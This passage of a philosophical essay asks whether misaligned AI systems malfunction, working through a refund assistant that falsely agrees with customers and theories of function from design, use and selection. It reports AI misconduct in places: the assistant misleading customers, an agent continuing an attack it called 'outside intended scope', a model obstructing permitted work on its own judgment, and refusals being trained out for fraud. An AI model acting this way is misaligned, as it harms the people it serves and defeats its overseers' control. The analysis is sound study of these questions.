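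People can also make a misaligned system behave as they want. Dung points out that a person may do what you want without sharing your goals, because you have power over them, and that the same could be true of an AI system. Suppose the retailer adds a filter that checks each of the refund assistant's answers against the returns policy and blocks the false ones. The model is as misaligned as before, because it still tends to agree with customers who are wrong. But those customers no longer receive false answers, so the chat service as a whole performs its function. Whether anything is malfunctioning therefore depends on whether we judge the model or the service.

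In each of these cases, the system's goal differs from what its designers wanted. When the standard is a human value instead, designers can knowingly build a misaligned system that works well. Boge's example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its loss function mostly rewards accurate shapes and does not reward explaining how proteins fold, which is one of the things protein-folding researchers want to understand. Boge says its makers consciously misaligned it with that aim. But they built it to predict shapes, and it does this so well that the work won a Nobel prize.

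The thesis that misaligned systems malfunction is therefore more plausible when misalignment is defined by designers' wishes. A system whose goals differ from those its designers wanted will usually malfunction once the difference affects its work, but a system that conflicts with human values may just be doing what its designers planned.

### Whether the intention came first

Both malfunction and the narrower definitions of misalignment depend on what somebody intended, and people can be mistaken or dishonest about that after something has gone wrong. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected result, or a result the person would have endorsed. Because nobody can observe an intention directly, almost any harmful result can later be called "unintended" unless someone specifies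 the relevant intention independently of the outcome. Misalignment would then explain every failure, and nobody could test that explanation.

Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by what people wanted and knew then, the system might well have been aligned. If transformers went on to cause severe harm, someone judging by results would have to call the system misaligned, even though nothing about it had changed. In negligence cases, courts try to avoid this error by judging an action by what people could have known at the time. Großmann recommends judging alignment the same way.

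To show that a system malfunctioned, one must therefore show, in addition to a bad result, that the system had the function before the failure and was supposed to perform it in conditions like those in which it failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) similarly separates defining a system's purpose from checking that the system works as specified.

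Sometimes there is good evidence that an outcome was unintended. The makers of the navigation app had checked that the county road could handle the traffic diverted by any single collision, so they plainly didn't want to overload it. Großmann also cites an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue anyway, so nobody had to infer afterwards that the attack was unintended.

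The refund assistant is a mixed case. Before the customer opened the chat, the lab had published a specification that called for honesty, so it can say that the assistant failed to do what the lab intended. The retailer had only told the assistant to settle complaints cheaply. If the retailer announces after a newspaper report that it never meant to mislead anyone, it may be telling the truth, or it may have formed that intention only after the story appeared.

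An intention can exist beforehand without being written down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't mention rotten peas, but a buyer who refuses to pay for them is not inventing a new condition, because law and custom fill in terms that the parties left out. Shops are likewise expected to tell customers the truth about refunds, and the retailer could reasonably say that this was too obvious to state. That explanation would be less convincing if its managers had known about the false answers for months and kept the assistant running because it saved them money.

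In other cases, there may be no earlier intention. Carlsmith asks whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, and suggests that the question may have no answer because they never thought about asteroids. One could ask instead what they *would* have wanted, but people usually ask this once they know what happened, so the answer is open to Großmann's objection. If the designers had no view and no custom supplies one, the robot's reaction is not a failure to do what they intended, even if it is disastrous.

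## Function from the designer's intention

The most obvious view is that an artifact gets its function from its designer. A corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody made it for that. The standard definition of an artifact, from the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, requires a maker with a purpose, and intention-based theories derive the artifact's function from that purpose.

On an intention-based theory, a new artifact has its function at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander holds that an artifact has a function if its designer selects it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. An inventor's first can opener is therefore for opening cans even if it never opens one. Failed prototypes are harder to explain for philosophers who derive functions from an artifact's history, because nothing like them has ever worked. Ruth Millikan, whose theory relies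 on such a history, appeals to the maker's intention to deal with them. This matters for AI because labs keep building new kinds of systems. If a lab's first model for summarising court judgments invents half the cases it cites, an intention-based theorist can still say that it is failing to perform its function.

The designer's intention also distinguishes an artifact's function from the other uses people find for it. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a car whose monotonous sound reliably lulls a child to sleep. If the child stays awake one night, the parent may feel that the car ought to have worked, but only past experience supports that expectation. If the car will not start, the owner can appeal both to past experience and to what competent engineers designed the car to do.

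This account works only if designers' intentions take priority over other people's. On Neander's view, someone who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function, so a soft heel would presumably be a malfunctioning hammer. Philosophers therefore distinguish *design functions*, which come from designers, from *use functions*, which come from users. But it isn't always clear who is a designer. Toyoshima and Jansen compare a pebble that someone intends to use against evil spirits with one that someone intends to use as a paperweight. Many people would call the first an amulet, and therefore an artifact, and the second just a pebble, yet it is difficult to explain why only the first person counts as a designer. For similar reasons, it is hard to say whether a retailer that writes standing instructions for a model is a designer or a user.

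Amie Thomasson also requires some success. In her view, something is a chair only if its maker intended to make a chair, largely succeeded, and had an idea of chairs that largely matched that of earlier makers. A failed prototype might then have a function, as Neander says, without being the kind of thing its maker meant to make.

Peter Kroes, a philosopher of technology, argues that an artifact's physical structure cannot supply its function. De Ridder discusses Kroes's example of the early steam engine that Thomas Newcomen designed to drive water pumps. The behaviour of steam and the arrangement of the boiler, piston and beam show that the engine *can* drive a pump, but not that it is *for* driving one, since it can also tear things apart. But Kroes also finds it mysterious how functions could relate to the actual object if they exist only in designers' heads. De Ridder similarly objects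 that a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks doesn't make the result a spacecraft by intending it to be one.

### Use plans and the ICE theory

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a theory that includes both intentions and physical capacities. The theory, explained in *Produced to Use* (Houkes and Vermaas 2009), starts from the *use plan*, a series of actions, including handling objects, that someone takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, one puts water in the pot, fills the filter with grounds, and so on. On this account, designing is mainly constructing such a plan and communicating it to others. Houkes (2008) argues in *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* that the account can accommodate people who never read the manual. This matters for chatbots, since few of their users are likely to have read the specification.

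The theory's name, ICE, stands for intention, causal role and evolution. In slightly simplified form, a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an artifact as its function, relative to a use plan, if and only if she meets three conditions:

- *I:* She believes that the artifact has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
- *C:* She can justify these beliefs.
- *E:* She has communicated the plan and these beliefs to other people, or has received the plan and testimony that its designer holds these beliefs.

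The makers of a coffee machine might meet the second condition with physics and prototype tests, while a buyer could rely on what is printed on the box. The plan's goal also determines which effects are functions and which are side effects. Cars transport people and make noise, but only transport helps their drivers reach that goal.

Functions are relative to plans, so one object can have several functions. Aspirin is a painkiller when people take an occasional large dose for pain, and a blood thinner when they take a small daily dose to prevent clots. Houkes and Vermaas point out that a phone with ever more features plays a part in many definite plans, or has no clear part in any. A general-purpose model is an extreme case, and on their view it lacks a definite plan, such as a plan to ask it about a shop's returns policy.

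They explain malfunction by contrasting proper use with effective use. Use is proper if it follows a plan that society recognises, usually because acknowledged designers produced it, and effective if it follows a plan that one can rationally expect to work. Designers make mistakes, so proper use can still fail. The customer with the broken kettle used the shop's assistant properly when she asked what the shop owed her, but she did not get what she wanted.

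ICE is strictly a theory of when people are justified in ascribing functions. Vaccari (2011) argues that the research programme behind it focuses on ascriptions and justified beliefs, and so doesn't give a persuasive account of what artifacts themselves are. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to report malfunctions as facts. Someone who says a kettle is broken means to describe the kettle, but two people with different evidence may be justified in ascribing different functions to the same object.

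Kroes distinguishes between ascribing and assigning a function. Someone who *ascribes* a function to an object expresses a belief that the object has it, and that belief may be false. Someone who *assigns* a function imposes it on the object. A lab assigns a function when it decides that its assistant is for giving honest help. A court that later says what the assistant was for is ascribing a function, and can get it wrong.

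### Designers who cannot be sure

The ICE conditions are awkward for trained models because a lab may not be justified in believing that its model can do what the lab wants. Suppose the refund assistant's makers had no evidence of its honesty except the scores from the raters, who rarely checked facts. Because those scores are poor evidence, the lab fails the second condition and cannot justifiably say that the assistant's function was to answer honestly, or that the assistant malfunctioned. The conditions would then let a lab avoid making defective products by not testing them, which would be strange.

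De Ridder addresses a related problem, in which a practical joker removes the microphone from a phone. Once the owner finds out, she no longer believes that the phone can transmit her voice, so under the original conditions she can no longer ascribe that function to it. De Ridder changes the conditions so that she can instead believe that the phone *should* have the capacity, either because it would have had it without the interference or because of what its designers communicated. Only the second reason helps with the refund assistant, because it never acquired the ability to contradict mistaken customers during training.

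De Ridder says that users can normally trust what designers tell them, because society expects designers to be competent and penalises those who aren't. The customer and the retailer could therefore be justified in saying that the assistant's function was to answer honestly, even though the lab could not, since it can hardly cite its own unsupported word as justification.

It is less clear that people should presume this competence in AI developers. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can hold a model's full set of behaviours, its training and its consequences in their head. But engineers can be justified in thinking a mechanism works without understanding every detail of it, because tests are also evidence. OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the statements in its specification as possible. A lab is justified in thinking its model works in roughly the range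 of situations where it has passed such tests. If the refund assistant had corrected mistaken customers in a good range of trials, its makers would have been justified in thinking it could do so in the shop.

Neander's simpler account avoids the problem because it only requires the designer to hope that the artifact will perform the function. It also gives the matchstick spacecraft a function, but we can exclude that case by requiring that the function be possible, as Baker does for malfunction. A lab that hopes for honest answers about refunds meets that requirement, unlike the mad designer.

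### Kripke's argument about machines

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that we cannot determine a machine's function by examining the machine alone, without considering its designer's intentions. The argument appears in a long footnote to his book on Wittgenstein, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets it out using a lecture Kripke gave in 1984. Kripke's target was the theory that minds are like programs running on brains, but his remarks about ordinary computers bear directly on malfunction.

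*Quaddition* is an operation that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a machine outputs 125 for 68 + 57, it may be adding correctly, or it may be a malfunctioning quaddition machine. If it outputs 5, it may be a broken adding machine or a quaddition machine that is working correctly. We can't tell which kind of machine it is from its behaviour "considered by itself", as Feser (2012) puts it in *Kripke contra computationalism*.

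More tests won't settle whether a machine is adding, because it answers only a finite number of questions before it wears out, and other operations will always agree with addition on all of them. Burgess gives the example of "nultiplication", which is the same as multiplication until the numbers exceed the count of particles in the visible universe, and then gives zero.

We must already know which program a machine is supposed to run before we can call it an adding machine on the grounds that it *would* add correctly whenever it wasn't malfunctioning. Otherwise, we can't tell which of its possible answers are malfunctions. Burgess calls this the most important point in Kripke's discussion. "This machine is malfunctioning" is incomplete in the same way as "this town is to the north", because a machine malfunctions *as an implementation of a certain program*. Physics may settle whether a machine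 departs from a given program, but not which program to hold it to. We hardly notice this with a pocket calculator because we know that people designed it to add. If it had fallen from the sky, we couldn't appeal to a designer's intention to decide which program it should run.

Philosophers have tried to explain what determines which function a machine computes without appealing to its designer. One suggestion is that the machine computes the simplest operation that roughly fits its answers, and addition is simpler than quaddition. Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that human judgements of simplicity would themselves need interpreting. Followers of David Lewis appeal to divisions in nature that don't depend on human thought, which make addition objectively more natural than its rivals. Burgess finds this hard to believe but says that Kripke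 needs to answer it. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that slightly extending the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute something is enough to avoid the circularity.

A different objection is that the designer's intentions don't settle a machine's function either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that Kripke raised the same doubt about people. Everything a designer has thought about "plus" may fit quaddition as well as addition, so appealing to her state of mind raises the same problem again. It answers that intentions also show in what people do. On this view, engineers make addition the machine's function when they treat a definition of addition as the standard, check the machine against it and can justify their verdict by it. But this raises the question of whose practice counts.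 In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) asks which of a computer's users gets to stipulate what it computes, and leaves the question open.

For trained models, the problem arises in a much more ordinary way than in the quaddition case. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that a bank uses to score loan applicants. Nothing in the network's original design made it a credit scorer, because with different training data the same initial network could have ended up identifying people's political affiliation or favourite films.

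Training data doesn't determine what a system is for either. One can describe the refund assistant as an honest adviser with a bad tendency to agree, or as a machine for agreeing with customers that works perfectly. The same weights fit both descriptions, yet the descriptions conflict over answers that customers receive every day, rather than over astronomically large numbers. One can decide between them by appealing to the lab's intention, though this is less definite than the intention of a calculator's designer, who has a specific operation in mind. People at the lab have in mind a standard that replies should meet, but no rule that determines every reply.

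### Four levels of intention

Software engineers routinely distinguish levels of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one scheme that starts with a customer's intention and moves down through the specification, the algorithm, the program and the machine code to the running machine. Each level defines what the one below it is supposed to do. If the chips running the refund assistant did their arithmetic correctly, they did what the program required, so nothing was wrong at that level.

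Labs do not write out an algorithm for replying to customers, so their intentions need a slightly different list:

- the *training objective*, or what earns a high score in training, such as raters' approval;
- the *desired behaviour*, or what people at the lab want the system to do, such as giving customers accurate help;
- the *written specification*, or what the lab has put down about that behaviour;
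- the *wider purpose*, or why the lab wants such a system at all, such as to make money or benefit humanity.

A single piece of behaviour can satisfy one level and fail another. SmartCredit's programmers trained it to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, but the bank wants to know who is creditworthy. If the old assessors had unfairly marked down self-employed people, a system that faithfully copied them would meet the training objective and fail to do what the bank wants. (If the bank only ever wanted a cheaper copy of its assessors, there is no failure at either level.)

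The desired behaviour can also differ from the written specification. In the encyclopedia's example, people want a phone app that blocks annoying calls from call centres, and the specification requires a blacklist of numbers, updated every few days. A call centre that got a new number since the last update would still reach them, so the app would meet its specification without doing what they wanted.

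OpenAI gives an example in which the specification and the wider purpose conflict. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply helps with the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to insist that the user first justify the business ethically. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit humanity, and one could easily think that having fewer tobacco companies would do that. But OpenAI says this is the company's goal and not one its models should pursue on their own. A model that obstructed the tobacco company for humanity's sake might serve the mission while violating the specification.

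The phrase "contrary to design" is therefore incomplete until the level of design is specified. The thesis that misalignment is malfunction requires the same source of function for every system, and "the designer's intention" is not a single source until that level is specified.

If the designer's intention determines function, an AI system's function is best identified with the behaviour its designers wanted. The training objective is usually only a means to that behaviour. A baker who sets a timer for forty minutes wants good bread, and a loaf that burns in that time is not a success. The designers' wider purpose is too remote to be the function. People make pencils to earn a living, but a pencil that sells badly isn't malfunctioning. The written specification is mainly evidence of the desired behaviour, and people revise specifications that turn out to misstate what they wanted.

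### Specifications as evidence

OpenAI's specification keeps changing, so anyone who cites it has to say which version applied. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an update on 18 August clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A customer who wrongly assumes that she has missed a deadline, for example, is relying on a false premise. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) includes a note that a further update on 29 October reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, and care. If a model had gone along with a false premise in July, the August wording would be weak evidence of what OpenAI intended at the time, because it might spell out an old intention or introduce a new one.

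It also matters whether a lab treats its text as a standard. The encyclopedia contrasts a specification with a mere description, which one corrects when it doesn't match the system. When a specification doesn't match, one corrects the system instead. OpenAI says its document is in many ways descriptive but is also a target. If training teaches a model something inconsistent with the text, the company may change either the model's behaviour or the text. If it changes the text, the old wording may not have expressed what the company wanted, or the company may have changed its mind. One therefore has to look at how the lab responds to a mismatch as well as at what it published.

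Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a slightly different kind of evidence because Anthropic also trains Claude with it, whereas OpenAI describes its document as written mainly for people. Part of Anthropic's written specification therefore enters the training objective, which should bring the two closer together. They can still diverge if training rewards a response that only appears to fit the text.

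Even a sincere specification can be vague. OpenAI concedes that "be honest" is not a complete decision procedure, and gives the conflict between honesty and warmth as an example. It wants its models to be polite without telling white lies. A vague intention is still enough to judge clear cases by. Telling a customer that she is too late for a refund when she has six weeks left is dishonest, or at least inaccurate, on any reading. If the assistant had wished her luck and suggested that she look up the policy, the lab's intention might not determine whether it had failed.

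It can also be unclear whose intention counts. Dozens of people have written parts of OpenAI's specification, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the result. Like members of a parliament voting for a law, these people may have wanted different things from the same text, so it seems reasonable to look first at what they jointly adopted. But if they chose a loose phrase because they couldn't agree, there may be no shared intention behind it.

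A lab's real intentions may also differ from its published ones. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version since replaced, warned that the public text might leave out some details, though it was supposed to be fully consistent with the intended behaviour. OpenAI has also committed to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue. If another lab made the same promise while its managers privately told engineers to keep people chatting for as long as possible, then on a simple intention-based theory, a model that wasted users' time in this way would be performing its function. On the ICE theory, users who had received only the published plan could justifiably ascribe the published function to the model and say that it was failing to perform it.

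The ICE answer is closer to how people treat other products. A manufacturer that sells a lock as burglar-proof can't answer complaints by showing that it never meant the lock to keep anyone out. But accepting the ICE answer means that function depends partly on what designers tell people, not only on what they intend.

### The verdict on the refund assistant

If function comes from the designer's intention, and the lab is the designer, the refund assistant malfunctioned. The lab wanted it to answer honestly and had said so publicly before the customer opened the chat. Honest answers about the returns policy were possible, and the customer was using the assistant as the lab intended. Agreeable answers earned high scores in training, but the lab used those scores only as a means of making the assistant helpful and honest. Even if the lab had tested the assistant too little to justify believing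 it was honest, the customer and the retailer could still rely on what the lab had published. The verdict is less secure if the retailer became a second designer by writing the standing instructions. The assistant was then also meant to settle complaints cheaply, and it settled this one at no cost to the retailer.

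## Function from use

A stone that someone regularly uses to sharpen knives is for sharpening knives, although nobody designed it. Cummins allows this in a footnote to *Functional analysis* (1975), and says the same of a block of wood kept to hold a door open. Theories that derive function from use extend the idea to things that do have designers. These theories suit general-purpose AI models because labs can't foresee most of their uses. If hundreds of law firms come to rely on a model to summarise witness statements, then that seems to be one of the things it is for, even if nobody at the lab had thought of law firms.

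### How much use it takes

A thing can happen to be useful for something that isn't its function. Conley (2023), in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, mentions a laptop that slips out of a bag and acts as a doorstop. Even deliberately using a thing for a purpose may not make that purpose its function. Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, imagines hammering a pin into the ground with a stone. We would pick a stone that made a good hammer, but if it cracked after a few blows, we wouldn't readily say that our hammer was malfunctioning, although we would say so if the handle of a real hammer broke.

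Toyoshima and Jansen disagree. On their account, a pebble used as a paperweight malfunctions if a strong gust blows the paper out from under it, because it fails to do what its user meant it to do. If they are right, the refund assistant could malfunction in any number of ways unrelated to refunds. A customer who used it to draw up a wedding seating plan could report a fault if it seated two relatives who don't get along next to each other. The shop would presumably answer that the assistant isn't for that. To defend this answer, the shop must distinguish what a thing is for from what people merely find it useful for.

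According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Beth Preston calls accidental functions, like that of a plate under a plant pot, *system functions*. She thinks a history of reproduction turns an effect into a proper function. Philosophers who base function on use need another way to explain how a use becomes a proper function.

They could require an established practice, which would exclude the laptop and the seating plan. But people often stand on chairs, and Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, denies that this is a proper function of chairs. Alternatively, they could require someone to communicate a plan for the use, as Houkes and Vermaas do in their ICE theory. This excludes improvisations that nobody passes on, but not those that spread. If a teenager discovers that a shop's AI assistant will do algebra homework and posts instructions, a thousand others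 may soon follow them, but the assistant would still not be defective as a shop assistant if it got the algebra wrong.

Scheele argues that an artifact's proper function also depends on social acceptance. He defines institutions as "stable patterns of action that are socially enforced" and argues that proper functions belong to such patterns. People enforce them partly by holding one another responsible. If a car won't start, its owner can blame the manufacturer or the mechanic who last repaired it, provided she was using it properly, but someone who falls off a swivel chair while standing on it can blame only herself. On this view, a designer's intention usually determines what an artifact is for because people have given designers that authority. If everyone began to use the artifact differently and came to accept the new use, its proper function would change.

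In *An Artefactual Theory of Precedent*, Ehrenberg shows how a habit can acquire this kind of force. Someone in a cafeteria puts her bag on a table for convenience and notices that other people then avoid the table, so she starts doing it for that reason. Others copy her, and in time people disapprove of anyone who sits down at a table with a stranger's bag on it. Ehrenberg regards law as an artifact. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026), he distinguishes a law's design function from its use function, and thinks we should pay more attention to what people do with the law now than to what they did with it originally. But he thinks a new use changes an artifact only once enough people consistently use it in that way.

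To apply Scheele's account to a trained model, we ask who answers for a failure. If a company sells a model to law firms for summarising statements, and compensates them when a summary is badly wrong, then summarising statements is clearly one of the model's proper functions. The case is less clear when people ask a general chatbot whether a rash is serious, perhaps as routinely as they stand on chairs, but its maker tells them to see a doctor instead. If people disagree about whether the maker is responsible for a bad answer, there may be no definite answer to whether giving medical advice is one of the chatbot's proper functions.

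One might object to Scheele that we blame the manufacturer *because* the car failed to do what it is for, so what it is for can't depend on whom we blame. Scheele could reply that the practice as a whole justifies each complaint, much as the rules of football justify a referee's decision even though the rules exist only because people go along with them.

### The coin machine in Panama

The best-known argument that function can change with use comes from Dennett (1988), *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. It describes the "two-bitser", a device in a drinks machine that engineers designed to accept US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device normally goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine treats the drink as paid for. The device sometimes makes errors, either going into Q when someone inserts a slug (a worthless piece of metal) or rejecting a good quarter.

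Now somebody ships the device to Panama and installs it in a machine there to accept quarter-balboas. These coins have a different design from US quarters but the same weight, thickness, diameter and material, so the device goes into Q for either coin. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States, where the coin is a kind of slug, but in Panama it is correct, and accepting a US quarter is an error. What counts as an error has changed because people are using the device to detect a different coin, even though its physical structure and origins are the same and it still has "Model A Two-bitser" stamped on it.

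Dennett concludes that the device counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, only because its designers, builders, owners and users share the intention that it be one. He doesn't deny that its origin matters, since one can still call it a two-bitser and count its errors accordingly. But he thinks that if more than one interpretation of its function is well supported, there is no further fact about which is right. Suppose the device stands in a hotel where half the guests pay with US quarters, and the owner banks them without complaint. There may then be no answer to whether it is *really* for quarters or for quarter-balboas.

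Whether a language model's output is an error can depend on what the model is being used for. A novelist might use a model to write lines for a crooked shopkeeper, who falsely tells a customer that she is too late for a refund. If a retailer uses the same model, with the same weights, for its help desk, and it tells a real customer the same thing when she has six weeks left, the sentence is an error. Someone who saw only the model and the sentence couldn't tell whether it was an error. Counting a model's errors in a laboratory test therefore depends on an assumption about what people will use the model for.

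### What a thing does and what it is for

Cummins sets aside what designers and users want, because he is mainly interested in how scientists explain things like hearts and brains. They often explain how a system does something complicated by breaking the task down into simpler things that its parts can do. A part's *causal-role function* is its contribution to such an explanation. In slightly simplified form:

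> Relative to an analysis of how system *s* can do *G*, part *x* has the function of doing *F* if and only if *x* can do *F* in *s* and the analysis adequately explains *s*'s ability to do *G* partly by citing *x*'s ability to do *F* in *s*.

The heart has the function of pumping because its ability to pump helps explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body. The heart also makes a noise, but this doesn't help explain circulation. But Cummins thinks a psychologist explaining some effect of the regular thump on people could say, without sounding odd, that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

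Causal-role functions therefore depend on what one is trying to explain. Suppose an accountant wants to know why the retailer pays so little in refunds. Part of the answer may be that the refund assistant agrees with customers who wrongly think they are too late for a refund. In that explanation, agreeing with them is the assistant's function, even if nobody at the retailer wanted it to mislead anyone or knows that it does.

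Like treating functions as dispositions, this definition seems to rule out malfunction, because *x* loses the function of doing *F* when it can no longer do *F*. Conley reports that some defenders of the approach accept this. Christopher Boorse, for instance, says that a can opener that can't open cans has the *intended* function of opening them, but not the function. The management theorist Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does has the same problem if taken literally, since nothing can fail to do what it does.

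Conley thinks Cummins's definition can account for malfunction, because whether something can do a job depends on the conditions. A failing heart cannot pump efficiently unaided, but it may be able to with medication. It can therefore satisfy the definition and still be dysfunctional, because it lacks the ability in *normal* conditions. Similarly, the refund assistant might be able to state the returns policy when a customer asks a neutral question, but not when she starts with a mistaken assumption.

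But this requires someone to specify the normal conditions. The refund assistant's normal conditions include customers who are mistaken, because of what people use it for. So the standard comes from how people use the assistant, and the causal analysis explains how it falls short of that standard.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a kind of function specifically for AI systems, with the standard built in. A system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. This definition applies first to whole systems. The paper, which is mainly about what the internal states of AI models represent, then derives functions for a network's components.

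The paper's example is a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions. Answering them is its function, even if its developers trained it to do something else, such as predicting the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Unlike a Cummins function, this is something the chatbot is supposed to do, so it can fail at it. The paper also appeals to the aims of researchers who study the insides of a model. They usually want to predict its failures and make it serve people better, so they are more interested in how it performs the tasks people use it for now than in what training happened to reinforce.

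The definition is broad because designing, deploying or using a system for some purpose is enough to give it that function. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to keep visitors on its website for as long as possible, and the visitors use it to get quick answers. The chatbot has both functions. One-line answers defeat the company's purpose and rambling ones defeat the visitors', so it malfunctions either way. Anyone who holds that every malfunctioning system is misaligned would then have to call this chatbot misaligned whatever it did.

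### Chatbots that state falsehoods

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the bridge in her town opened, and it answers "1887" when the correct year is 1903. The answer is wrong, but it may still be a very good continuation of the text, since a date should come next and plenty of bridges opened in the 1880s. Whether the chatbot has failed therefore depends on whether its function is to answer questions or to predict text.

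In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to calling such falsehoods "hallucinations". They call them "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. The word "hallucination" suggests that a process for perceiving the world has gone wrong. But the model produces its false statements by the same process as its true ones, and they argue that this process is designed to produce text that sounds right. On this view, a chatbot that gets the bridge wrong is working as its makers built it to.

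A model can produce a falsehood without anything unusual happening inside it and still be defective. Similarly, a kitchen scale that was badly calibrated at the factory weighs everything by the same process. It is defective even if it gives the right weight for a bag of flour and the wrong weight for a pinch of yeast.

The argument also fits a base model better than a finished product such as ChatGPT. Post-training can reward the wrong things, but developers who use it are plainly trying to get more than plausible text.

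Even if a lab trained its chatbot only to predict text, a company that puts it on a website and invites people to ask questions has deployed it to answer them. The chatbot can then work as its makers trained it and still malfunction in the job people have given it. The same is true of the two-bitser when it accepts a US quarter in Panama, since the factory built it to do exactly that. A line under the chat window saying that answers may be wrong doesn't change the chatbot's job, just as a kettle is still for boiling water even if its leaflet admits that some kettles fail. Answering questions would not be the chatbot's job if the company offered it only for inventing stories and people used it only for that.

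### The fraudster's use

Suppose a criminal uses a lab's model to write letters that trick pensioners into giving him their bank details. By the definition of deployment functions, writing these letters seems to become one of the model's functions, because he is an agent and he uses it for that. If the model later refuses, as the lab trained it to, its refusal is then a malfunction, although the lab would say that the model was only now working properly.

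If the woman who asked the chatbot about the bridge was using it to learn the date, even though it got the answer wrong, then the man who gets a refusal was using the model for fraud. One could reply that he only tried to. But the woman also failed to get what she wanted, so the same reply would mean that the chatbot didn't malfunction when it answered her. Toyoshima and Jansen point out more generally that if a function exists only while a thing is performing it, the thing can never malfunction with respect to that function.

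A better reply is that, by Dennett's own condition, the intentions that fix a device's function must be shared. People who put slugs into drinks machines use the machines to get free drinks, but the owners don't share that intention. If slugs became common, Dennett would expect owners and designers to develop a more sensitive detector, and nobody would say that they had broken the machine by improving it.

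Scheele can also exclude a lone fraudster, because someone who uses a thing improperly can't shift the responsibility when it goes wrong. If the model refuses to write a man's fraudulent letter, he has no claim against the lab. But Scheele allows that one artifact may have different proper functions among different groups of users. Suppose a gang runs its fraud as a business, teaches recruits which prompts work, and punishes anyone who departs from the method. The gang has an established practice, a communicated plan and social enforcement. Denying that the model is for fraud even within the gang would require ranking the lab's or the public's view of its use above the gang's, and the definition of deployment functions doesn't include a ranking.

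An artifact can malfunction even when someone is using it for a bad purpose. Franssen discusses a bank robber whose gun is jammed. The gun is malfunctioning, even though nobody should rob banks, because guns are for firing. Similarly, if the fraudster asks the model to translate an ordinary sentence into Polish and it produces gibberish, it has malfunctioned as a translator. Its refusal to write the letter is more like a fingerprint lock preventing a gun from firing for a thief. However, if the gang obtained its own copy of a model, trained the refusals out and sold it to other criminals, that copy would be for fraud on any theory that bases function on design or use, and any remaining refusals would be defects.

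### The verdict from use

If any use confers a function, the refund assistant had at least two. The customer used it to find out what the shop owed her for the kettle, which it failed to tell her, while the retailer used it to settle complaints cheaply, which it did. The definition of deployment functions supports judging the assistant a failure in the first use and a success in the second.

If only accepted uses count, the assistant malfunctioned. People go to a shop's help desk to learn its terms, shops invite them to, and customers who get the wrong terms expect the shop to put it right. Settling complaints by misinforming people is not an accepted use of a help desk. This verdict depends on what shoppers continue to expect, not on the lab's specification, so it would hold even if the lab had never said it wanted its model to be honest. But if shoppers came to treat chat assistants as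 an obstacle to reaching a person, and stopped relying on what the assistants told them, it would become harder to say that this one was for telling customers what they were owed.

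## Function from selection and reproduction

Manufacturers still make kettles because earlier kettles boiled water and people who wanted hot water bought them. *Etiological* theories define a thing's function by this sort of history, as the past effect that explains why it, or its type, exists or persists. To find out what the refund assistant is for, one would ask how it came to be the way it is and which of its effects kept it that way.

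### Functions in biology

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) retells Christopher Boorse's counterexample, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people explains why the leak is still there, but it isn't the leak's function, and the leak wouldn't be defective if someone survived.

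Other versions, including those of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, require a process of selection. Garson (2024), who defends one in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of zebra stripes, whose function is probably to deter biting flies. An effect comes after its cause, so the deterrence that helps explain today's stripes must have happened in earlier generations. Flies avoided striped zebras, which therefore left more offspring than stripeless ones, and this is part of the reason zebras have stripes now.

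These theories explain malfunction easily. A heart's function depends on its ancestry, but its ability to pump depends on its present condition, so a heart that can't pump can still have the function of pumping. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling, which also depends on history and not on what a person can do.

The theory also appeals to anyone who wants to report malfunctions as facts. Garson holds that functions do not depend on anybody's values, goals or interests. Even when minds do the selecting, he says, the history of selection determines the function, whatever anyone thinks about it now. If AI models get their functions this way, a court could use a model's training records to establish what the model was for.

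### Copying lamps and plates

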